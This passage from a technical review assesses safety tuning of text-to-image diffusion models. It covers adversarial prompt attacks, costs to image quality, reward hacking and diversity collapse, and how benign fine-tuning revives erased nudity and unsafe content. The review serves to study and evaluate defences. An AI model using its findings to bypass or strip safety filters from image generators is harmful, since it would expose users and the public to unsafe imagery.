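The same comparison shows that results on ordinary prompts can be misleading. SafeCLIP, here a retrained text encoder and not the reward of the same name, had a rate of 24.0 percent on I2P's sexual prompts but 65.4 percent on Ring-A-Bell's adversarial ones. AdvUnlearn, an erasure method trained against adversarial prompts, stayed at or below 1.1 percent on all five prompt sets. Training against adversarial prompts evidently helps, but most reward and preference methods have not been trained this way.

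For models tuned with a reward, the evidence is thinner and mostly about nudity. ShieldDiff's figure of 3.3 percent under an automated search dates from 2024 and was measured with the same detector used for its reward. *FlowErase-RL* stayed below 15 percent on all six of its sets, including one from an attack designed for models that have already had a concept removed. Kumar and colleagues report no adversarial test, so SafeDiffusion-R1's strong results on ordinary prompts are not evidence of robustness.

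The results also depend on which model the attack targeted. Prompts that defeat the original model may fail on a tuned one only because the tuned model responds to different wording. Anyone who downloads the tuned weights can search for new prompts that defeat that model, which is a tougher test. Liu and colleagues don't specify which model their attacks targeted.

Methods that don't change the model's weights are a useful benchmark for fine-tuning, since a developer could use them instead. Han and Lee used a steering agent to cut the average rate of inappropriate images on adversarial prompts from 49 to 17 percent. They also estimated the highest rate a user should expect in a batch of 25 prompts, which fell only from 96 to 69 percent. Some batches can therefore be very bad even when the average is low. The AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 papers report only average rates.

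*Inference-Only Prompt Projection* (2026) claims rates of inappropriate images 16.7 to 60.0 percent lower than those of strong methods that tune the model, across four datasets and three diffusion models. If a tuned model produced inappropriate images 20 percent of the time, this method would produce them 8 to about 17 percent of the time. The claim comes from the method's own developers, but it suggests that changing the weights isn't always the safest option on new prompts.

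### Models, languages and harms still untested

Ruan and colleagues' re-test of AlignGuard comes closest to independent replication among these results. No comparable check of SafeDiffusion-R1 or FlowErase-RL seems to exist. Both papers date from May 2026, and each method's designers also chose the prompts, detectors and competing methods used to test it.

The base models are old. SafeDiffusion-R1 used Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 2022, and AlignGuard's newest model is SDXL from 2023. FlowErase-RL used FLUX.1 Schnell, and Han and Lee steered Stable Diffusion 3 without changing its weights, but both models date from 2024. Newer generators often follow long and indirect prompts better, which could help them recognise a harmful request or carry it out. The existing results don't show which effect is stronger.

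The tests also use English prompts. In a model that accepts other languages, safety tuning in English may carry over to a translated prompt if the text encoder gives it a vector similar to the original's, but may not if the vectors differ. A simple test would be to translate I2P and compare the rates of unsafe images before and after tuning. A translated nudity prompt would count only as new wording, which is the easiest kind of novelty.

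For harms other than nudity, the adversarial evidence for tuned weights comes mainly from AlignGuard. That evidence is an average over seven categories, so it could hide a weakness in harassment or illegal activity like the one in SafeDiffusion-R1's results. Some harms also fall outside I2P's categories. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for offensive words that a model writes inside a picture. A nudity reward built on NudeNet would not penalize a picture of a slur on a shop sign, because the picture shows no exposed body parts.

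## What safety tuning costs on harmless prompts

The tests so far used unsafe prompts, but most requests are harmless, and safety tuning changes the images they produce too. A developer needs to know whether the tuned model still draws two dogs when asked for two, and whether the dogs vary from one image to the next.

### How a safety update reaches harmless pictures

The denoiser uses the same weights for every prompt, so safety tuning can affect harmless prompts too. Kumar and colleagues train LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ in all the attention layers, about 2.4 million parameters in total. When a layer receives the vector $x$, these matrices change its output by $BAx$, which is rarely exactly zero. Suppose $A$ has a single row, and training on nudity prompts has aligned it with the vector for bare skin. A prompt about swimmers whose vector has the same length and a cosine of 0.3 with that row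 gets 30 percent of the change that bare skin gets, while a prompt about a bicycle may get almost none.

A penalty can also affect harmless images. Nudity detectors rarely return exactly zero, and GRPO enlarges small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prompt is "a beach", three pictures show empty sand and score −0.02, and the fourth includes a swimmer in a bathing suit and scores −0.06. The advantages are about 0.58 for each empty beach and −1.73 for the picture with the swimmer, the same as an explicit picture would get in a group with three clean ones. A reward term for matching the prompt wouldn't offset this penalty, since the prompt mentions only a beach.

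Some rewards also favour bland pictures. Kumar and colleagues' longer list of safe phrases includes "a simple, clean image" and "a minimal still-life image", and a picture can move closer to both by leaving things out. That could explain why GenEval accuracy fell to 10.8 percent with a more varied set of phrases. But the paper's appendix lists these phrases under a different run, which scored 48.8 percent, so the explanation is uncertain.

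Evidence that tuning simplifies images is clearer outside safety work. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, with an object detector as the reward. Its images became simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.

### Better composition and a worse FID

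SafeDiffusion-R1, Kumar and colleagues' method, gives mixed results on harmless prompts. The table shows its GenEval accuracy in percent after training on nudity prompts alone, and after training on those plus more than 7,100 compositional prompts similar to GenEval's.

| Task | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Nudity prompts only | With compositional prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.81 | 96.88 | 99.06 |
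| Two objects | 39.65 | 43.94 | 61.36 |
| Counting | 31.56 | 35.00 | 30.00 |
| Colours | 74.73 | 78.19 | 76.33 |
| Position | 3.00 | 4.00 | 9.75 |
| Right colour on each object | 5.75 | 6.75 | 10.50 |
| Overall | 42.08 | 44.12 | 47.83 |

Almost two thirds of the rise to 47.83 percent comes from the two-object task, while counting got slightly worse. Since the added prompts resemble the test, this result mostly shows that a developer can teach composition and safety in the same run. The run on nudity prompts alone better isolates the effect of safety training. Its gain of 2 points could be due to chance, because the difference has a standard error of about 1.5 points even if all 2,212 test images are independent. Still, the result suggests that the training did not seriously damage composition.

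FID, however, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28 on captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, while the CLIP score barely changed (0.313 to 0.311). The erasure methods UCE and ESD did much better on the same test, with FIDs of 37.41 and 40.73.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs. This is unconvincing as a full explanation. The untuned model's pictures are also generated, so the 37.35 already includes their mismatch with photographs. A policy gradient also moves the model in a direction set by the reward, rather than making it copy the training pictures. If all the pictures earn the same reward, the average update is zero.

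In the paper's comparison of rewards, every run trained on generated pictures, yet the effect on FID varied widely, which also suggests that the source of the pictures does not by itself explain the rise. The untuned model started at 90.91 in this comparison, so only changes within each test are comparable. SafeCLIP with 2,000 harmless prompts added less than 1 point, the shifted-prompt reward added 7.6, and the negated CLIP score, which ruined the images, added 76.6. The runs also differed in their prompts. On COCO captions, leaving out the safe phrases lowered FID from 52.28 to 48.50, removing a quarter of the rise. AlignGuard, which also trains on generated pictures, raised FID by only about 1 point.

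The reward model is a more likely cause of the rise in FID. SafeDiffusion-R1 scores images from harmless prompts with HPSv2, which predicts what people like. When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro with an HPS reward, its images drifted towards vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, which would make them less like ordinary photographs. To test this, a developer could train Stable Diffusion 1.4 with plain HPSv2 on the harmless prompts only. If FID rose by a similar amount, safety training would explain little of the increase.

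The penalty for drift may not have prevented such a change. Kumar and colleagues report that the KL divergence stayed below 0.05 throughout training, but their formula compares the current model's probabilities with those of the model that generated the latest batch. A low value therefore means that each round changed the model only slightly. Over 300 rounds, slight changes in the same direction can move it far from the original model.

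### Errors that FID and the CLIP score miss

FID doesn't measure whether a model follows its prompts, because it never uses them. The CLIP score does use the prompt, but it reduces the picture to one number, and a picture with two vases instead of three can score as well as the correct one. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, from July 2026, examines how much these metrics miss.

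Its main test is TIFA, which checks a generated picture by having a vision-language model answer questions about it, such as how many dogs it shows or what colour the book is. The benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The GenEval column averages four tasks, leaving out position and the colour of each object because the untuned model nearly always fails those two. The last column is the average attack success rate over five sets of nudity prompts. DES is a safety method that retrains the text encoder, and SAGE is the paper's improved version of it.

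| Method | Part changed | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | GenEval | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 |
| DES | Text encoder | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 54.2 | 0.4 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 18.1 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 24.87 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 36.2 | 7.4 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 59.8 | 1.2 |

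DES is the clearest case of a loss that the standard scores, FID and CLIP, don't show. Its FID is better than the untuned model's, yet its TIFA score is 4.7 points lower, and on questions about food its TIFA score falls from 84.1 to 71.1. The CLIP score for food prompts is about the same as for other subjects. AdvUnlearn and MACE lose the most on TIFA, but their FID and CLIP scores are clearly worse too.

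The team looked for the cause in the text encoder. It first measured how widely the vectors $z_i$ of $B$ harmless prompts spread around their mean $\bar z$:

$$S=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

After DES training, $S$ was 80 percent of its original value. If the vectors for "three dogs" and "two dogs" move closer together, the denoiser receives a weaker signal about which one the user wants. The team also compared each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after training, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. With five neighbours in each list and three in common, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. Among DES's question categories, those with less overlap lost more on TIFA, with a correlation of −0.90.

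A correlation across a few categories is weak evidence of cause, but SAGE tests the idea directly by adding two terms to the DES loss. The first penalises the encoder whenever the spread falls below its original value, and the second preserves the pattern of similarities between neighbouring prompts. The first term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, and the second alone raised it to 76.0, almost the untuned model's score. Using both gave a slightly lower TIFA than the second alone (75.4) but also a lower attack success rate (1.2 percent instead of 1.7).

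Preserving the old structure is risky because some harmless prompts were originally close to nudity. The second term therefore shifts the tuned vectors towards the word "nudity" before comparing them, which trains the encoder to keep its structure under that shift. In a smaller test, removing the shift raised attack success from 1.1 to 4.3 percent.

### What carries over to tuned denoisers

This diagnosis applies to methods that change the text encoder. SafeDiffusion-R1 trains only the denoiser, so the prompt vectors stay fixed and can't contract. The team states that SAGE doesn't apply directly to fine-tuning the denoiser. Similar prompts could still become harder to tell apart inside a tuned denoiser, but the paper didn't measure that.

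The warning about scores carries over better, since TIFA and GenEval can evaluate pictures from any model. RECE, which edits the denoiser, loses 4.6 points on GenEval with almost no change in FID. Kumar and colleagues also tested RECE, and their figures for the same four tasks average 55.6 percent, close to the 56.2 in the table. SafeDiffusion-R1 averages 63.5 on those tasks after training on nudity prompts alone and 66.7 with compositional prompts, both above the untuned model. Its FID worsens while composition stays intact, the reverse of the problem in DES, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

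The paper also includes one preference-tuned denoiser, AlignGuard, which lowered TIFA on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 79.1 to 75.9, although its developers had found little change in the standard scores on version 1.5. Scores on activity questions fell the most, from 72.3 to 66.9, while counting scores rose slightly. SAGE had about the same TIFA score as AlignGuard, 75.7, but a lower average attack success rate (12.2 percent, compared with 36.5 percent for AlignGuard). The paper includes no denoiser tuned by policy gradients.

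### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking, to clipping, which is meant to limit how far an update changes the probability of a denoising step.

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the old model's prediction for a step minus the new one's, $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in that step, and $z$ the noise that the program drew. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

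$$\log\rho=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2s^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot z}{s}$$

The first term is never positive, and the second averages zero. The sampled steps cluster around the old prediction, so moving the prediction in any direction makes them less probable on average. The ratios therefore sit below 1, and steps from highly rewarded pictures rarely reach the upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$. In the team's measurements with Flow-GRPO, clipping never occurred at that limit. It affected only steps that had become less probable, mostly at the end of denoising.

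GRPO-Guard cancels the first term and rescales the second so that the ratios have a similar spread at every step. It also reduces the variation in update size between steps from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5. The table shows the effect. Quality is the average of three other reward models' scores, with the untuned model set to 1. No run used a KL penalty.

| Model and training reward | Reward before | Reward, plain GRPO | Quality | Reward, GRPO-Guard | Quality |
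|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, writing text | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| SD 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, writing text | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard has higher quality than plain GRPO in every row, with nearly the same reward, and people comparing 100 pairs of pictures on each of two tasks also preferred it. It didn't fully restore Stable Diffusion 3.5's quality after training on GenEval. The quality measure also misses some defects. In the PickScore row, plain GRPO seems to improve quality, but the model drew nearly identical faces with different seeds and distorted body proportions.

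Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping can't fix a reward that scores the wrong things highly. Hong and colleagues worked on the reward itself. In pairs of pictures, one with visible defects such as extra limbs and one without, HPS scored the defect-free picture higher only 53 percent of the time. Their detector, ArtifactReward, built from about 200 examples, did so 80 percent of the time. Adding it to HPS training raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

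### Different seeds, similar pictures

The nearly identical faces are an example of diversity collapse. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why a penalty for drift only slows this collapse. The ideal model from the derivation of DPO multiplies each picture's original probability by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the picture's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If two pictures start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.30 and 0.28, the first becomes 1.2 times as likely as the second with $\beta=0.1$, 7.4 times with $\beta=0.01$, and almost 500 million times with $\beta=0.001$. The penalty also acts only through pictures that the current model generates, so once the model stops generating some kind of picture, the penalty has no samples through which to restore it.

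The team measured the effect with 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts, using HPSv2 as the reward. Distance is the average difference between pictures generated from the same prompt, and recall measures how much of the untuned model's range the tuned model still covers. DRIFT is the team's own method.

| Model | Training | Distance | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | None | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
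| SD 1.5 | GRPO | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| SD 1.5 | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| SD 1.5 | DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | None | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GRPO | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | GRPO with KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | DRIFT | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a group with similar rewards, leaving out the extremes. It also adds random noise to the prompt's vectors during training and gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group. In separate tests, training on pictures with similar rewards increased diversity by 9 to 31 percent compared with choosing pictures with widely varying rewards, and adding noise increased it by 3 to 15 percent compared with no noise.

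DRIFT achieves a much higher reward than the other methods and preserves more distance between images. But its training bonus uses the same distance measure as this comparison. On recall, DRIFT is barely better than GRPO with a KL penalty, and most of the lost range of images is not recovered.

These figures matter for SafeDiffusion-R1 because it also uses GRPO with HPSv2, on a nearly identical base model. A loss of variety would raise FID, which compares the spread of the two batches as well as their averages. Kumar and colleagues report no measure of variety, so this is a guess. Their training may also have been gentler. *FlowErase-RL*, which does use a safety reward, reports reduced variety but does not quantify it.

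None of the three countermeasures has been tried with a safety reward in these papers. Wang and colleagues trained on GenEval, text and PickScore; Liu and colleagues on PickScore and HPSv2; and Hong and colleagues on preference and prompt-matching rewards. The correction to clipping should transfer most easily, since the bias it corrects comes from the Gaussian steps and doesn't depend on what the reward measures.

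DRIFT could conflict with safety. If only one picture in a group is safe, choosing similar pictures may discard it, and training would lose the signal it needs. If only one is unsafe, that picture gets the bonus for being different. A developer could avoid both problems by using DRIFT only on harmless prompts, where variety is worth protecting.

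## How later fine-tuning brings suppressed images back

People who download a safety-tuned model often train it further, for example on watercolour illustrations, photographs of a new product or captions in Arabic. Several studies have found that this benign fine-tuning can bring suppressed content back, even though it uses only harmless images. It usually relies on the ordinary denoising loss, which has no term for safety and so does not preserve the earlier safety tuning.

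The person doing the training may not notice the loss of safety, because the model gets better at the task they care about. Alam and colleagues fine-tuned models treated with eleven safety methods on ordinary captioned photographs. FID improved for all eleven, and the CLIP score never fell. FID improved by 64 points for the model treated with FMN and by 57 points for the one treated with AdvUnlearn, the two erasure methods whose models lost the most safety by the team's measure.

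### Concept resurgence

In *Unstable Unlearning* (October 2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues described this effect and called it concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on images that did not show the erased content, usually with 1,000 steps of LoRA training. The erased content was 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object, or a group of four unsafe themes (hate, harassment, violence and self-harm).

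For the unsafe themes, the team tested the models on I2P prompts whose images Q16 had flagged as inappropriate at least 70 percent of the time. The fine-tuning data also came from I2P, but only from prompts for which Q16 had flagged none of ten sample images. The table shows how often the unwanted content appeared before and after fine-tuning, in percent. ESD, EraseDiff, Scissorhands and SalUn retrain weights by gradient descent. UCE calculates its edit directly from a formula, and MACE combines the two approaches.

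| Method | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 54.7 | 84.0 | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| EraseDiff | 31.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 40.3 | 84.8 | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 84.0 | 87.2 | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 27.5 | 31.9 | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
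| UCE | 64.9 | 67.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

ESD, EraseDiff and Scissorhands lost most or all of their effect. The paper's table omits the original model, but the choice of test prompts implies that its rate was at least 70 percent. Rates of 84 to 88 percent therefore probably mean that the suppressed images returned almost completely. The seventh method, SDD, has no result for unsafe content because it left the model unable to draw anything.

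UCE's unsafe rate barely changed after fine-tuning, but 65 percent of its images were already unsafe, so fine-tuning had little safety to undo. The same is true of SalUn. A stable rate is evidence of robustness only if it started low, and for unsafe content MACE comes closest to that. UCE seems much more robust on celebrities. It removed nearly all of them, and they stayed removed after fine-tuning. It also faced a harder test, because Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights instead of a LoRA.

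Before fine-tuning, Iron Man appeared only in images from the model treated with MACE. After fine-tuning, he appeared in 10 to 37 percent of images for every erasure method except UCE, where the rate was zero. These rates are rough because the test used only five prompts.

The team repeated part of the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ESD suppressed unsafe content far better than it had on version 1.4, with only 15.5 percent of images flagged, but fine-tuning raised the rate to 78.0 percent. Strong initial suppression therefore did not prevent unsafe content from returning. With UCE, the rate again started high and rose slightly, from 65.2 to 71.5 percent.

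Erased concepts can return after only a little fine-tuning. Ten celebrities erased with MACE began to return within 20 steps of fine-tuning on 250 images. Erasing more celebrities or objects at once made them come back more strongly with only one of the seven methods tested, ESD. This is mildly encouraging for developers who want to suppress many kinds of content, though the test did not include unsafe themes.

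Erased content sometimes returned on prompts that didn't ask for it. For example, a model that had unlearned cars generated a car when prompted for an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of cases, and the team measured it only for objects. The same failure with nudity would be more troubling, because a user with an innocent prompt would have no warning.

The paper calls its fine-tuning images "unrelated", though they were similar in kind to the erased material. They showed other celebrities, characters or objects, or came from the harmless part of I2P. This is like adapting a portrait model to new faces, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when someone trains the model on landscapes.

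Suriyakumar and colleagues also raise the question of responsibility. A model can still produce unsafe content after its developer has done everything possible to remove it and a customer has trained the model only on harmless pictures, and it is unclear which of them is responsible.

### Ten harmless subjects in a row

In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on ten other subjects in turn, with 50 images and eight epochs for each. They used a language model to choose subjects ranging from closely to distantly related to the erased concept. When the erased concept was golf balls, the subjects ranged from golf clubs to piano keyboards. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated the training images, and a classifier removed any that showed the erased concept.

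The table gives the results for nudity, measured on 20 prompts from I2P. The figures are the percentage of images in which a classifier detected nudity. It did so in 95 percent of the original model's images. The last column, which does not appear in the paper, shows how much of the removed content came back:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\text{after}-\text{before}}{\text{original}-\text{before}}$$

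| Method | Before | After four subjects | After ten subjects | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receler | 0 | 53 | 61 | 64 |
| MACE | 16 | 68 | 70 | 68 |
| ESD | 24 | 76 | 73 | 69 |
| SA | 64 | 88 | 94 | 97 |
| SPM | 72 | 76 | 73 | 4 |

About two thirds of the nudity returned for the three methods that had removed most of it. SPM looks stable only because it had removed little nudity. MACE, which held up well on unsafe themes in the earlier study, did badly here. The two studies could both be right, since they used different kinds of unsafe content, training images and judges, but a method that does well in one test may not do well in another.

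Most of the nudity returned within the first four subjects, but the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* contradicts itself about which subjects came first. One passage says the subjects were ordered by increasing similarity to the erased concept, which would put the most distant first, while others say the most similar came first. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) follows the second description. If that is right, the nudity may have returned because the first training images were harmless but similar to nude pictures. If the most distant subjects came first, images unrelated to nudity were enough to bring it back, which would be more worrying for ordinary users. The supplement lists the subjects for golf balls and Van Gogh's style but not for nudity, so readers can't check which order was used.

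George and colleagues count a concept as revived when the classifier detects it in at least 30 percent of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. Nudity apparently never revived in the MACE and Receler models by this rule, even though the classifier found it in 70 and 61 percent of their images. Their CLIP scores stayed at 0.23 and 0.28, compared with 0.32 for the original model, because the pictures matched their prompts poorly. The CLIP condition makes sense for testing whether a model has regained a skill, but the classifier's figure is more relevant to safety because it includes nude pictures that don't match the rest of the prompt.

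*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* summarises the study as showing that fine-tuning revives erased content for every method examined, but the detailed results are more mixed. The original model drew recognisable golf balls in 98 percent of test images. After all ten rounds of fine-tuning, the rate was 54 percent for the ESD-u variant and 46 percent for SalUn, but only 11 percent for UCE and 4 percent for Receler. UCE also kept dogs at 5 percent and the cartoon character Pikachu at 2 percent. It failed on Van Gogh's style, where the rate was 31 percent before fine-tuning and 53 percent afterwards.

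### A benchmark for harmless fine-tuning

Since each study chose its own training images and settings, a developer can't easily use them to compare methods. SPQR, which Alam and colleagues first released in November 2025 and later revised, was meant to provide a common test. It fine-tunes each safety-treated model in one of three ways:

- The Lite profile trains a LoRA of rank 8 for 1 to 3 epochs.
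- The Moderate profile trains only the cross-attention layers for 3 to 8 epochs.
- The Standard profile trains every weight in the denoiser for 10 to 20 epochs.

The team fine-tuned the model on three kinds of harmless data, with about 5,000 images in each set. The general data was COCO photographs with English captions. The multilingual data used COCO captions translated into Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi. The domain data was either artistic (such as cartoons, ink drawings and oil paintings) or medical (scans with neutral descriptions). After fine-tuning, the team used NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard to evaluate the model's response to harmful prompts.

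Each model then received a robustness score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The table shows the scores for eight of the eleven methods. The first three columns use English captions, and the last two use the Standard profile.

| Method | Standard | Moderate | Lite | Four languages | Art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
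| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

The formula gives the scores a very different meaning from the share of safety each method kept. RECE's 0.980 does not mean that it kept 98 percent of its safety, nor does FMN's 0.149 mean that it lost almost all of it.

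### What the robustness score measures

Let $h$ be a model's harm rate on the test prompts. The robustness score depends on how much the rate changes during fine-tuning:

$$R=\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}}$$

If nothing changes, $\Delta$ is zero and $R$ is 0.5. A score above 0.5 means the model became safer during fine-tuning, and a score below 0.5 means it became less safe. Readers can recover the change from a published score using $\Delta=\ln\frac{1-R}{R}$.

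The result also depends on the units of $h$. SPQR's safety score is $S=1-h/100$, which implies that $h$ is a percentage. In that case, FMN's score of 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, from 11.6 to 13.3 percent. The next table shows the same calculation for other methods, using their safety scores and results with the Standard profile on general data.

| Method | Harm before (%) | Score | Implied change (points) | Implied harm after (%) |
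|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 6.2 | 0.980 | −3.9 | 2.3 |
| UCE | 7.4 | 0.942 | −2.8 | 4.6 |
| ESD | 6.4 | 0.684 | −0.8 | 5.6 |
| SalUn | 0.2 | 0.726 | −1.0 | below zero |
| MACE | 0.4 | 0.657 | −0.7 | below zero |
| STEREO | 0.8 | 0.383 | +0.5 | 1.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.6 | 0.159 | +1.7 | 12.3 |
| FMN | 11.6 | 0.149 | +1.7 | 13.3 |

On this reading, seven of the eleven methods became safer, and the worst became only slightly less safe. That is hard to reconcile with the frequent breakdowns that Alam and colleagues report. Some values would also be impossible, because a harm rate can't fall below zero. SalUn's score of 1.000 with the Lite profile would require a drop of at least 7.6 points from a starting rate of 0.2 percent.

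Treating $h$ as a fraction between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the change could then be at most 1 in either direction and every score would lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Many of the published scores fall outside that range.

Different test prompts might explain part of the mismatch, since the robustness scores for general data come from one collection of harmful prompts, ViSU, while the safety scores may combine several. But a method with an average harm rate of 0.2 percent could have a rate of 7.6 percent on ViSU only if ViSU made up a tiny part of the test.

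Another experiment by Alam and colleagues adds to the doubt. After fine-tuning with the Standard profile on general data, they reapplied the original safety method to see whether it would repair the damage. They report that RECE recovered 86 percent of its earlier safety level, ESD 81 percent and FMN 60 percent. But according to the formula, the RECE and ESD models had become safer during fine-tuning, so they should have had no damage to repair.

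Neither the paper nor its supplement reports the harm rates after fine-tuning, which are needed to check whether the published scores use a different formula or scale. Until those rates are available, the scores are best treated as a tentative ranking and can't be used to estimate how many more unsafe images a fine-tuned model will produce.

Even as a ranking, the formula, if applied as written, can give a method a high robustness score partly because the method was less safe initially. A method that leaves a harm rate of 0.4 percent can improve by at most 0.4 points, which limits its score to about 0.60, while one that leaves 6.2 percent can reach 0.998.

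The same problem affects the overall SPQR score, which combines safety ($S$), prompt adherence ($P$), quality ($Q$) and robustness in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{SPQR}=\frac{4}{\frac1S+\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1R}$$

If fine-tuning doesn't change a model at all, its robustness is only 0.5, so it would get 0.8 overall even with perfect scores on the first three components. RECE scores higher, at 0.956 in the main results table. The text of the paper gives 0.608, but this is probably an error, because RECE's four component scores (0.938, 0.973, 0.934 and 0.980) combine to 0.956.

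To test whether the ranking depends on their choices, Alam and colleagues changed the steepness of the curve, the weights of the four components and the scaling of the quality scores. The top three methods stayed the same in all nine variants. This is evidence that the overall ranking doesn't depend on one particular setting, but it doesn't show whether the harm rates were correct.

### Styles, languages and newer models

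If the ranking is roughly right, the kind of harmless data makes a large difference. All eleven methods scored higher after training on art and medicine than after training on the four languages. Nine of them also scored lower with translated captions than with English ones. ESD, for example, scored 0.684 with English captions, 0.227 with Arabic and 0.261 with Hindi. The captions probably account for most of the gap between the English and multilingual results, because both datasets build on the same photograph collection.

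Style adaptation is perhaps the most common reason to fine-tune an image model, and it did comparatively little damage in these tests. Adapting a model to a new language is more concerning, though the individual scores vary erratically. FMN scored 0.710 after training on Spanish and 0.042 after Hindi. The paper lists a single random seed for its training runs and no variation between runs, so part of such a gap may be chance.

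Alam and colleagues conclude that LoRA training is usually less harmful than training the whole network. Six of the eleven methods scored higher with the Lite profile, which uses LoRA, than with the Standard profile, and STEREO improved from 0.383 to 0.923. But the Lite profile also trains for far fewer epochs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of LoRA from that of less training. AdvUnlearn, FMN, SPM and UCE scored lower with LoRA despite the shorter training.

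A separate test of LoRA size isolates the effect better. When the rank rose from 4 to 8 to 16, ESD's score fell from 0.981 to 0.942 to 0.867 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.819 to 0.671. The same pattern appeared for SPM and AdvUnlearn and on two other base models. A larger LoRA can change the model more, and apparently also removes more of the safety. Raising the learning rate caused a similar gradual decline. The team describes its standard settings as mid-range, but the listed learning rate is the highest it tested, so the benchmark may represent fairly aggressive fine-tuning.

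The choice of test prompts matters as well. After the same fine-tuning on general data, the team compared results on ViSU, I2P and Ring-A-Bell:

| Method | ViSU | I2P | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.905 | 0.727 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.819 | 0.726 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.670 | 0.384 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.607 | 0.020 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

ESD performs passably on ordinary harmful prompts but very poorly on adversarial ones. AdvUnlearn has the lowest Ring-A-Bell score of all eleven methods, even though its developers trained it against adversarial prompts and it resisted them better than its rivals in tests without later fine-tuning. Resistance to adversarial prompts and resistance to further training are evidently different properties, so developers have to test for both.

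Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the team tested ESD and UCE on four other base models. The table gives their robustness scores with the Standard profile.

| Base model | ESD, English | ESD, four languages | UCE, English | UCE, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.942 | 0.571 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.688 | 0.308 | 0.937 | 0.584 |
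| SDXL | 0.603 | 0.321 | 0.861 | 0.601 |
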